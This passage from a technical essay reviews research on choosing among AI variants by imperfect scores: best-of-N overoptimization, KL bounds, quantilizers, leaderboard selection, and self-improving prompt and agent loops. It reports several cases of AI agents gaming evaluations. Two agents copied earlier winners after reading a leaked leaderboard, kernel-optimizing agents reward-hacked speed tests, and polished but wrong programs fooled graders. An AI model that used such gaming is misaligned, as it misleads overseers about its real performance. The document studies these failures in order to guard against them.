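where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying each variant's true value by this chance and adding up the results gives the expected true value of the winner. If true value rises with the score up to a single peak and then falls, the team should stop at the first N for which one more candidate does not help. Gui and colleagues prove that no larger N will do better in that case.

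Reviewing every variant could take a great deal of work. An easier check is to compare the average true value of the top-scoring eighth with that of the whole pool. If the top eighth's average is lower, that is a warning to use fewer candidates. Such failures were rare in the experiments on language models and occurred only in code generation.

### Why a small distance from the original is not enough

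If large pools are risky because they reach unusual variants, one possible response is to limit how far selection can depart from an ordinary random choice. The usual measure of this departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the new process makes each outcome, then averages these values, weighting each by the outcome's probability under the new process. It is zero when the probabilities have not changed.

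For best-of-N it is easy to calculate. Selection makes a candidate at quantile u of the ranking (0 for the bottom, 1 for the top) Nu^(N−1) times as likely as before. The average logarithm of this factor is

log N − (N − 1)/N

using natural logarithms. The divergence is 1.4 for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. If some candidates have tied scores, these figures are upper bounds. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, credits Beirami and colleagues with establishing the bound for language models.

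The slow growth of the logarithm can make best-of-N look gentle, but the divergence doesn't distinguish a shift toward good candidates from a shift toward bad ones. Wahi illustrates this with a system that has five possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

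The score is nearly right for the three common outputs and badly wrong for the two rare ones. A random output has an expected true value of 0.31. Best-of-N raises this to 0.68 at N = 8, mostly by selecting output c. At N = 100 the expected value falls to 0.29, slightly worse than a random output. At N = 1,000 it is 0.10, because nearly every choice is output e. Even then, the divergence is no more than 5.3, the logarithm of 200.

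A much smaller shift can also increase the error. In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but the scorer wrongly gives one of them a point. Raising that output's probability from 33% to 40% produces a divergence of only 0.013 and increases the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.40. Raising one of the other outputs to 70% produces a divergence of 0.28 but reduces the overestimate to 0.15.

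If the score can overstate true value by anything from 0 to 1, a shift with divergence d can increase the average overstatement by at most √(d/2). This limit is 0.31 for best-of-2 and 0.84 for best-of-10. For best-of-100 it is 1.34, which gives no protection because the overstatement can never exceed 1.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that staying close to the original model is an even weaker safeguard when error is heavy-tailed. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. Developers commonly add a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the original. The paper proves that if the error is heavy-tailed and true value is not, some models earn an arbitrarily high average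 score at a divergence close to zero, with no more true value than the original.

Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. A model could behave as before 99.9% of the time and produce outputs with errors above 10,000 the rest of the time. This would raise its average score by more than 10, with a divergence of about 0.02. If the error were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, errors that large would be so improbable that the same shift would have a divergence of about 50,000, and any reasonable penalty would prevent it.

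They also prove a version for selection, where a team keeps every candidate scoring above a threshold. With heavy-tailed independent error, the average true value of the kept candidates falls back to the whole pool's average as the threshold rises. With sufficiently light-tailed independent error, that average grows without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that whether optimising the measure is counterproductive depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal.

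Heavy tails may not be common in practice. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores and found nothing extreme enough to cause the problem. But they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a reward model for chat differs from an enforcement score.

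The guarantee for light-tailed errors holds only if the error is also independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the test measures unusually good and unusually bad candidates exactly, but adds large normal errors to the scores of those within one standard deviation of the average. The score is right on average at every level of true value. Yet nearly all the very high scores belong to candidates from the middle group, so a team that keeps raising its threshold ends up with candidates at most about one standard deviation above average. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence between error and true value explains why quality declined in earlier experiments with reward models.

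### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits the damage without requiring the owners to know what the fault is. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents it as a safer alternative to AI systems that maximise a goal which may leave out something their operators care about. A quantilizer ranks the options and picks one at random from the top share q, such as the top 10%, whereas a maximiser takes the highest-scoring option.

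A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the pool, so it is at most 1/q times as likely to choose any given option as a random pick from the whole pool. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of a random pick, whatever form the harm takes. If 0.5% of variants game the score and q is 10%, the chance of deploying a gaming variant is at most 5%, even if all the gaming variants rank at the top and the team has trained a million variants.

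The drawback is a lower expected gain when the score is sound. In the earlier example, true catch rates averaged 70% and the scores had a reliability of 0.5. The table compares the options for a team with 1,000 variants.

| Choice | Greatest chance of a gaming variant | Expected true catch rate if no variant games |
|---|---|---|
| Random variant | 0.5% | 70.0% |
| Random variant from the top 10% | 5% | 75.7% |
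| Random variant from the top 1% | 50% | 78.6% |
| Highest score | 99.3% | 80.5% |

Choosing from the top 10% instead of taking the winner lowers the catch rate by nearly 5 points, but it also lowers the greatest risk from 99.3% to 5%. That would be worthwhile if a gaming enforcer could do serious harm, but not if the team could easily detect and replace it.

Training fewer variants gives similar protection. Keeping the best of 10 makes any variant at most 10 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random draw, the same limit as choosing at random from the top 10%. But the average member of the top 10% scores 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10 averages 1.54. A team that has already trained 1,000 variants would therefore do better to draw at random from its top 100 than to pick 10 at random and keep the best.

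LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. This is a fair objection when the options are all the actions an AI system might take, since nobody can list and rank them. But a team with 1,000 finished enforcers can rank them and pick one at random from near the top, provided it is willing to deploy a variant that didn't score highest, such as the one ranked 57th.

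The guarantee depends on how many variants in the pool game the score. If 5% do, choosing at random from the top 10% allows up to a 50% chance of deploying one. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) discusses the underlying assumption for systems that learn from human demonstrations, which is that the people who write the score may overlook some failures, but not the ones they often commit themselves. For enforcers, the corresponding requirement is that a variant picked at random from the pool would be acceptably safe to deploy. If deploying even one gaming variant would be catastrophic, 5% of the pool is too many.

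The limit also applies only to a single round of selection. If a team made a second batch by copying variants from the top tenth of the first, then drew from the top tenth of that batch, gaming variants could become up to 100 times as common as in the original pool. A share of 0.5% could then reach 50%, not counting any variants that started gaming the score in the second round.

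## What happened when the best of many was chosen once

Whether a larger pool helps or harms depends on the errors in the score. Researchers have tested this mostly on language models, because one model can easily write hundreds of answers to the same question. They then choose one answer by its score.

### Early measurements with a stand-in for people

Most of these experiments take their scores from reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. Researchers had often seen quality fall when they optimized too hard for such scores, but measuring the effect carefully would have taken a huge number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of human raters.

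Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They had it compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. For each question, one of these proxy models picked the answer it scored highest out of n, and the researchers treated the gold model's score for that answer as its true value.

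As n grew, true value rose and then fell. The results fitted the formula

gain in true value = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between selected and ordinary answers, α measures how fast selection helps at first, and β measures how fast the harm builds up. The gain is largest at d = α ÷ 2β and disappears at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with n, the decline can take a long time. If the peak came at 10 candidates, the winner would remain better than a random answer until n reached about 740. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

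The harm built up more slowly with larger proxies, and more training data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A larger language model wrote better answers and gained less from selection, but it peaked at almost the same distance.

If normally distributed random error had been the only problem, true value would have kept rising with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy might learn to score longer answers higher because longer answers were better in its training data. With enough candidates, the top-scoring answer would be so long that the extra length no longer helped.

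These results are four years old and come from models of the GPT-3 generation, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate a score strategically. They warned that the trends might not hold for more capable systems. They also used a gold model in place of human judgment, so they counted its mistakes as true value.

### Newer tests found few declines

Gui and colleagues avoided that last problem by using tasks whose answers a program can check. They took a public data set in which four language models had written 32 answers to each question, and tested 13 reward models on five tasks (mathematics, science, general knowledge, following instructions and writing code), for a total of 65 pairings of a task and a reward model.

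In six pairings, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the full set. All six involved writing code.

| Reward model | Best number of candidates | Loss from using 32 instead (percentage points correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 |

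Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. Where the best number of programs to choose from was 1, a random program was more likely to work than the one the reward model scored highest. A large reward model was not necessarily safe, since Nemotron has 340 billion parameters.

The incorrect programs with high scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, and they were more likely to be valid code, define the requested function and include a description of it. But they were 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or checks of their own output. Gui and colleagues don't claim that the polish caused the high scores. Still, an enforcement team should watch for the same pattern if a language model grades its variants' incident reports, because a well-written report of an imaginary violation might score highly.

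Whether a score was safe to use also depended on which language model had written the answers. With Eurus as the judge, when the number of candidates rose from the one that worked best to 32, performance fell by 1.1 points for programs by Llama 3 8B and by 17.8 points for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. An enforcement score that worked well for variants of one base model might therefore fail for variants of another.

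A deliberately crude scorer based on verbosity did much worse than the trained reward models. Its top-scoring answers were worse than average on all five tasks. Like a count metric, it rewards quantity.

Gui and colleagues also found one clear failure in mathematics. They had a language model write 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and scored the answers with four reward models. With both the problem and the answer as input, no reward model showed a reliable decline in the share of correct choices. With only the answer as input, Tulu-3 8B's share of correct choices peaked when there were 4 answers to choose from and was 6.0 points lower when there were 256 (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8 points).

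The format of the failing test may have contributed to Tulu's failure, because it presented the answer as a message from the user instead of a reply by the assistant. The test also left out the problem, but that alone does not seem to explain the failure. Tulu showed no reliable decline when Gui and colleagues replaced the problem with a note saying that it had been omitted, or when they attached the wrong problem. A team that uses a language model to grade enforcers should therefore check the grader again whenever the team changes how it presents the logs.

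Declines were much rarer here than in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. One likely reason is that the pools held 32 or 256 answers, compared with up to 60,000 in those experiments.

### Capping the number of candidates

Gui and colleagues used the check on top-scoring answers to decide when to limit N. They divided the questions in each pairing into two halves and applied these steps:

1. On one half, compare the four top-scoring answers to each question with the average of all 32.
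2. If the top four are worse on average, find which N between 1 and 32 gives the most correct answers on that half. Otherwise, keep N at 32.
3. Use the chosen N on the other half, and measure the gain over N = 32.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

In the six pairings with bad top scores, the cap raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points on questions not used to set it. The average gain across all 65 pairings was 0.85 points, because most needed no cap.

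Rank accuracy, a simpler check, predicted where a cap would help almost as accurately as the check on top scores did, and the difference was within the margin of error. It measures how reliably a reward model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, and guessing would score 50%. The six failing reward models had rank accuracies between 39% and 54% on the code task, so they were also bad at ranking ordinary programs.

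A team could therefore have found the bad scores in these data by checking a random sample of answers, but a random sample could easily miss a flaw that appeared only in the very top scores.

### One bad program among 114

A single answer is much simpler than an enforcer. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) studied selection among whole programs, which is closer to choosing among enforcers that differ in their code. The programs search DNA for motifs, short recurring patterns that show where particular proteins bind. AI agents wrote each program in one attempt, without seeing how it scored.

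Smith scored the programs on a small test with 15 synthetic data sets, then ran them on 53 sets of real DNA that were not used in the choice. The programs came from two pools, one of 114 programs by agents whose instructions laid out the steps of the scientific method and one of 83 scored programs by agents without those instructions.

Programs that did better on the small test generally did better on the real DNA. But the top scorer in the pool of 114, which scored about 0.87 on the small test, did badly on the real DNA.

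To see how the number of candidates affected the choice, Smith repeatedly drew N programs at random and kept the one with the highest score on the small test. In the pool of 114, the winner's result on real DNA got worse as N grew, because larger draws were more likely to include the bad program. A draw of 15 different programs would include it 13% of the time, and a draw of 57 half the time. In the other pool, which had no such program, the winner's result improved with N and then levelled off.

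The failure therefore didn't require repeated rounds of improvement. But it depended on one program, so it gives only a rough idea of how common such programs are. The difference between the pools also doesn't show that the longer instructions caused the failure, because if one program in 114 is bad, a pool of 83 will contain no bad programs about 48% of the time.

Selection on the small test also passed over the best program. The program that scored highest on real DNA got 0.876 there but only 0.802 on the small test, about half a standard deviation above its pool's average. In any large draw, some other program would almost certainly have beaten it on the small test.

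In the second pool, a temporary data leak let two agents cheat by reading the study's leaderboard and submitting copies of an earlier winning program. Smith deleted all 36 runs from the affected period. If the copies had remained, best-of-N might well have chosen one, and the team would have credited a new agent with old work. An enforcement team that lets AI agents write its variants should prevent those agents from accessing earlier winners and their scores.

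### Choosing less strictly

A cap reduces the influence of a faulty score by shrinking the pool. Another option is to keep a large pool but sometimes choose a candidate below the top. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tested a rule called Soft Best-of-n, which chooses each candidate with a probability proportional to

e^(λu)

where u is the candidate's score, converted to a percentile between 0 and 1, and λ sets how strict the choice is. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and at very high values the top scorer always wins. Suppose three variants are at the 100th, 90th and 50th percentiles. With λ = 5, their chances are 59%, 36% and 5%. With λ = 50, the top variant's chance is over 99%.

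HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for setting λ, needs a sample of candidates with known scores and true values. For a given λ, it weights each candidate by how likely the rule is to choose it, then measures whether score and true value rise together among the likely choices. If they do, a stricter choice would help, but if higher scores go with lower true value, the choice is already too strict. HedgeTune looks for the λ at which the relationship disappears. This works best when true value rises with the score up to a single peak and then falls, because a more complicated pattern could produce several such values of λ.

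In one test, Khalaf and colleagues deliberately used a flawed score. They generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the score match true value for all but the top 5%, where higher scores meant lower true value. Once n reached about 50, Soft Best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true value than always choosing the top-scoring answer.

They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, as Gao and colleagues had done, and in some runs added errors to 25% of the training labels. Where ordinary best-of-n rose and then declined, Soft Best-of-n reached the same peak without the decline. For some reward models, which were misleading from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the score.

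Softening and capping seem to be about equally effective. Gui and colleagues tested a similar softened rule on their six bad pairings, and it also gained 9.2 percentage points on unused questions. Capping has the advantage of requiring fewer candidates. Unlike the quantilizer, both methods need some true values to set them.

### Private variants on a public ranking

AI companies have used a form of best-of-N on whole models. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the organisers let a few companies test many variants in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before it released Llama 4.

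In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Part of such a gain may be real if the variants differ in quality, but the best of 27 equally good models would still score, on average, about two standard errors above its true level.

Readers of the ranking cannot correct for this unless they know how many variants a company tried. They also could not be sure that the version available to the public was the one on the ranking, because the organisers did not guarantee that the two matched.

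Companies that tested more models also collected more of the visitors' questions and votes, which they could use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in the training data from 0 to 70%, the win rate on a separate test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A high rank could therefore reflect training on Arena questions as well as selection among variants.

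Some of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company with models on the ranking, so they have a stake in how it treats smaller competitors. They say their own experience of submitting models led to the study. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out a model before release. After the researchers asked about unequal treatment in November 2024, the organisers published a policy in which they promised to show models to visitors at consistent rates, but Singh and colleagues say they still saw disparities.

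They recommend that the organisers publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to, say, three private variants at a time. Both rules would also suit public tests of enforcers, such as those Nouri proposes. If each vendor could enter 27 versions and reveal one, buyers would be comparing vendors partly on how many versions each had entered.

### Choosing one enforcer instead of many answers

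Most of these experiments involve hundreds of separate selections. The 6-point drop on MATH-500, for example, is an average over 500 problems. The reward model chose a new answer for each, so a bad choice affected only one problem. An enforcement team chooses one variant and uses it for every case, so the same average risk could mean a small chance of a very bad result.

Choosing only once also makes it harder to set a cap or use HedgeTune. Gui and colleagues could find the best N on half of the questions and apply it to the rest, but a team with a single batch of enforcers has no earlier batch to learn from. If it measured the true value of every variant, it could choose by those measurements and wouldn't need a cap on the original score. A cap would be more useful to a team that chose a new enforcer every month with the same test, since it could use earlier batches to set the cap. Even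 then, the results for Eurus suggest that the team should set the cap again after changing the base model.

A reward model scores each answer once, whereas an enforcement score usually combines results from many test cases, so much of its random error cancels out. Combining results does not remove a flaw that affects every case.

The size of the pool will depend on how the variants differ. Training hundreds of enforcers separately could be very expensive, so a team might have only a few dozen, as Meta did. Rewriting an enforcer's instructions or code costs far less, and a team could produce hundreds of these variants without thinking of it as a large search.

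Smith's study is the closest match for that kind of search, and it suggests a safeguard that needs less testing than Smith did. Smith ran almost every program on real DNA, but a team with 114 enforcers could take the ten that scored highest on the original test, run only those on fresh, realistic cases, and choose the one that scores best there. This would probably eliminate a variant that succeeded only because of a quirk in the original test. The winner's score would still partly reflect luck on the fresh cases, so the team would need a third set of cases to estimate how well its chosen enforcer will perform.

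## What happened when selection was repeated over many rounds

A team that has chosen an enforcer will often make new variants of it and choose again. Real improvements can accumulate over these rounds, but so can mistakes, because each new batch is based on the previous winner, even if it won by luck or by gaming the score. Three experiments from 2026 repeated this process with language models doing jobs other than enforcement, and their results were very different.

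### Reported gains and real gains

Hu and Tang had small language models from the Qwen family rewrite their own instructions. The models sorted questions into 50 categories (a task called TREC), sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories (Banking77) or solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." Each of the 20 rounds had three steps:

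1. The model reads its current instructions and four examples of its mistakes, then writes four new versions.
2. The loop scores each version on a set of test items, which stays the same in every round.
3. If the best of the four beats the current version, it takes over. Otherwise the current version stays.

Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on 600 held-out items. They fixed their hypotheses in writing before the main runs, and ran each combination of model, task and test size eight times. The table compares loops that used 16 test items with loops that used 256. All figures are in percentage points, and 1.5B and 7B are model sizes in billions of parameters.

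| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Final score minus real accuracy, 16 items | Final score minus real accuracy, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

With 16 items, the final score exceeded real accuracy by 13 to 20 points. On Banking77, the recorded improvement averaged 12.5 points, while real accuracy barely changed. Some sets of 16 items happened to be easy, which explains little of the gap. When the gap for the starting instructions is subtracted, the inflation in the second half of the runs still averaged 13.6 points with 16 items and 1.7 with 256.

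The loops generally did not make the models much worse. In a smaller exploratory study, Banking77 accuracy fell by 5.4 points with 16 items, but that loss did not recur in the main runs. The main risk for an enforcement team using a similar loop would therefore be believing that its models had improved when they had not.

In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every new version on the held-out items and found that most rewrites did not improve the instruction. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, and on TREC between 75% and 100% of first-round versions were better than the original. After that, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the current one, depending on the model and task, and the average change was a loss of between 0.2 and 13.5 points. The easy improvements have already been made to an enforcer in use, so further rewriting would probably resemble the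 later rounds.

Hu and Tang tested this by starting a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from already competent instructions. With 16 test items, the loops' apparent gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77. The real changes were −1.5 and +0.2, neither clearly different from zero. With 256 items, the apparent gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

An established tool, GEPA, had the same problem. It improves instructions by having a language model analyze where they fail, and it keeps a pool of candidates rather than a single version. When it started from strong instructions and chose among candidates using 16 items, the reported gains were 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

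A larger test did not always produce a better result, because it can leave fewer evaluations for trying other candidates. With the same total number of evaluations, GEPA found about 91 candidates using 16 test items and 9 using 256, and its real gains were similar. For MIPROv2, a tool that chooses from a fixed set of proposed instructions, the larger test raised the real gain on TREC from 5.8 points to 11.4 but took sixteen times as many evaluations. A team with a fixed number of evaluations might do as well with a short test and many variants, as long as it did not trust the winner's score.

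### How a lucky version becomes hard to replace

In theory, repeated selection can make a system steadily worse while the log shows only gains. Hu and Tang prove this for a simple case in which every new version is equally harmful and the team draws fresh test items each round. Suppose each rewrite of an enforcer's instructions lowers its true catch rate by 1 point, and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the team knows the current version's catch rate exactly. If the team tries one rewrite per round, the rewrite looks like an improvement and is adopted 42% of the time, so the catch rate falls by about 8 points over 20 rounds. If it tries four per round, it adopts one 89% of the time, and the catch rate falls by about 18 points.

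Reusing the same test items can slow this decline, because a version that took over partly by luck keeps its lucky score, which later variants must beat. Suppose the current enforcer really catches 60% of violations but caught 12 of the 16 in the test. A new variant that really catches 70% must catch at least 13 to replace it, and has a 25% chance of doing so if its luck is independent of the current version's. If the current enforcer had caught 10, close to its real rate, the better variant would have had a 66% chance.

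Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. A lucky version is hard to replace, which keeps out many harmful rewrites along with some good ones. The effect is weaker when new variants share more of the current version's luck. Its high score is much less of an obstacle to near-copies that succeed on the same 12 violations for the same reasons.

The evidence for lock-in is weak. Across several runs with 256 items, 61% of first-round versions beat the current one on the reused test, compared with 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that was better on the held-out items fell less, from 50% to 16%, so the loops seem to have missed real improvements. But nearly all of the late improvements were under 1.8 points, which is about the margin of error of the held-out measurement. The share of versions with larger improvements fell from 32% to 2.3%, almost as steeply as the share that beat the current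 version on the reused test.

Fresh items did not solve the problem in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried them. Over three TREC runs with 64 items, loops with fresh items adopted 33 new versions, compared with 16 for loops that reused their items. A larger share of those adoptions was harmful (39% against 25%), and the final real gain was smaller (14.4 points against 21.3). Three runs are too few to be conclusive, and the two sets of loops differed in other ways. Still, the result gives teams a reason not to assume that new test cases every month will produce a better enforcer, even though new cases do remove an old winner's accumulated luck from the next comparison.

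In the main study, the models' examples of mistakes came from a separate pool and never included the test items they had failed, so the inflation came entirely from choosing among versions. An enforcement team might well show a language model the planted violations that the current enforcer missed and ask it to write better instructions. The new instructions could fit those particular violations, which would inflate the score further.

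### What stricter rules and unused items can correct

An obvious response to bad adoptions is to demand more evidence before replacing the current version. Hu and Tang compared the simple rule of keeping whatever scores better with three stricter ones:

- **Significance test:** adopt the best new version only if its advantage is statistically significant.
- **Select, then confirm:** choose the best version on half of the items, and adopt it only if it also wins on the other half.
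- **Pilot-based rule:** use an earlier experiment to estimate how often rewrites help and by how much, and adopt a version only if it is probably better in light of that estimate.

None of the alternatives to the simple rule improved whole runs overall. With 16 items, final real accuracy averaged 2.1 points lower under the pilot-based rule than under the simple rule, and 1.6 points lower under select-then-confirm. Neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. The significance test lost much more on TREC, 7.4 points with the small model and 12.3 with the larger one. It accepted three rewrites in 16 runs, so it rejected most of the large early improvements.

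The stricter rules had looked better when Hu and Tang judged isolated decisions, each on fresh items. With 16 items, the simple rule lost an average of 0.47 points per decision, and the pilot-based rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it adopted a new version in 8% of cases instead of 44%. More than half of the versions it did adopt were still harmful, so it was not much better at telling good versions from bad ones. Such caution might benefit a team that replaces a well-tuned enforcer once a year, but in a loop that starts from a crude version, rejecting too many new versions can do more harm than occasionally adopting a bad one.

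A small set of unused items is more helpful for measuring how much the loop really gained. Hu and Tang scored the starting instructions and the late-round instructions on 64 items the loop never used. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the 16-item loop. Across 151 runs, the loops' own reports overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, and the 64-item check removed that bias. The typical (root-mean-square) error of a single report fell from 15.5 points to 5.7.

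That is still large, since the real gain in those runs averaged 6.2 points. A team with one loop could easily measure a gain of 6 points when the real gain was zero. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

The check also doesn't improve the enforcer or recover better variants that the loop discarded earlier. If the team ran it every month and kept whichever version did best, the 64 items would become another selection test, and the winner's score would be inflated in the same way. Like any fresh test, the check would also miss a flaw that both sets of items share.

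These results come mostly from small models and tasks with clear right answers, and only the instructions varied. An enforcer can behave differently from run to run on the same logs, which would add more random error to each comparison. Under Hu and Tang's model, this extra error would increase the winner's curse if the real differences among variants stayed the same.

### Selecting for one trait and losing another

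The loops above used a score that measured accuracy, which was what their owners wanted. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the score leaves accuracy out. They put 20 agents in a market for arithmetic. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and the numbers changed between rounds.

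Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged one unit for every token an agent wrote (a token is a word or part of a word). An agent whose balance fell below zero was removed and replaced by a new one. Claude wrote the new agent's instructions by varying those of one of the five most profitable survivors.

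The payments put strong pressure on the agents. In the market with fines, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, but the first agents were right 37% of the time. In the market that charged for tokens, an average first-round agent wrote 309 tokens to earn 100 units, so it would have gone bankrupt in its fifth round.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral control without payments, in which two random agents were removed each round and random survivors supplied the instructions for their replacements. This control matters because the rewriting alone might change the agents in some direction, even without selection. The table gives averages over ten runs of each kind.

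| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding agents with surviving descendants (of 20) | Share of final agents from the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Charging for tokens made the agents much cheaper but nearly always wrong, with accuracy falling from 37% to 10%. In the control, which had no selection, accuracy drifted upward to 67%, which suggests that selection had a larger effect than the fall alone indicates. The upward drift, perhaps due to Claude's tendency to make instructions more elaborate when it rewrites them, was not statistically significant with ten runs, but the final difference between 10% and 67% was. The same drift may account for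 a good part of the improvement in the market with fines.

Accuracy fell because agents that write less also calculate less carefully. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was almost as high in the control (0.78), so selection did not create it. Breeders use the term "correlated response" for this kind of change, in which selecting for one trait also changes a related one. By the end, instructions in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while agents in the other market had instructions to work step by step and check their calculations.

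No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, and the Claude model that rewrote the instructions did not know the rule either. So none of them could have planned to save money by giving bad answers. An investigator searching the agents' reasoning for such a plan would have found nothing wrong, even as the population became useless.

Selection also removed most of the variety. In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, every final agent descended from a single founder. About two agents left per round in both the token market and the control, so the difference came from which agents were copied, not from turnover. If an enforcement team's variants all descended from one recent winner, any fault in that ancestor could be present in all of them. Keeping a few older variants from unrelated lines would take little effort and give the team alternatives to return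 to.

A team could easily create a version of the token market by accident. Suppose it replaced its slowest or most expensive enforcers each month with modified copies of the cheapest, and checked only that each one had returned a verdict. If the cheapest enforcers cost less because they skim the logs, eventually all the enforcers would skim them.

Pilgrim and colleagues meant their experiment to show that this can happen, and it provides little evidence about how often it would. They used one model and one kind of problem, and chose some settings after a pilot run. Few real customers would keep paying in full for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. But arithmetic is easy to check, while an expert may need several hours to check an enforcer's verdict that nothing was wrong, so some owners might not notice wrong verdicts for a while. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market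 that charges for both errors and tokens.

### A loop after which agents cheated less

The main counterexample comes from Weco AI, a company that builds AI research agents. All five researchers behind Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, work there, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the system works. Their system, AIDE², improves an agent whose job is to edit code repeatedly until it scores better on some measure, for instance by training a more accurate model. Each round has four steps:

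1. Weco's existing research agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, reads the code and grades of earlier agents and rewrites the code of the current best one.
2. The rewritten agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, works on a varied set of tasks with a fixed budget for each. It sees a public score for every solution it tries.
3. The system grades the solutions it hands in on private data that this agent cannot see, and averages the results over the tasks and several repeated runs.
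4. If the average beats the current best agent's grade, the rewritten agent replaces it.

The system tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own product, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The more surprising result concerns reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score stands for. Srikanth and colleagues tested for it on a kind of task the loop had not used, asking agents to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then used the kernels to train three ordinary models. They counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but either lost over half of that gain in training or crashed.

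The starting agent did this in 55% of cases, the best agent after 47 rewrites in 39%, and the final agent in 32%. Weco's product did it in 39%. The selection grade did not measure performance on these tasks.

The test covered only 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program, and the drop was from 21 cases to 12. If the cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the drop would run from about 2 to 45 percentage points. The figures also come from a single line of agents in one run, so it would take several more runs to know whether such loops usually reduce reward hacking.

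If the fall is real, hidden grading is the most likely explanation. An agent would gain nothing from tricks that raised its public scores unless they also worked on the private data. There is some direct evidence that hidden grading changed which agents won. About a quarter of the rewrites that the system graded and rejected had beaten the current agent on the public score. A loop that chose by public scores would probably have adopted some of them.

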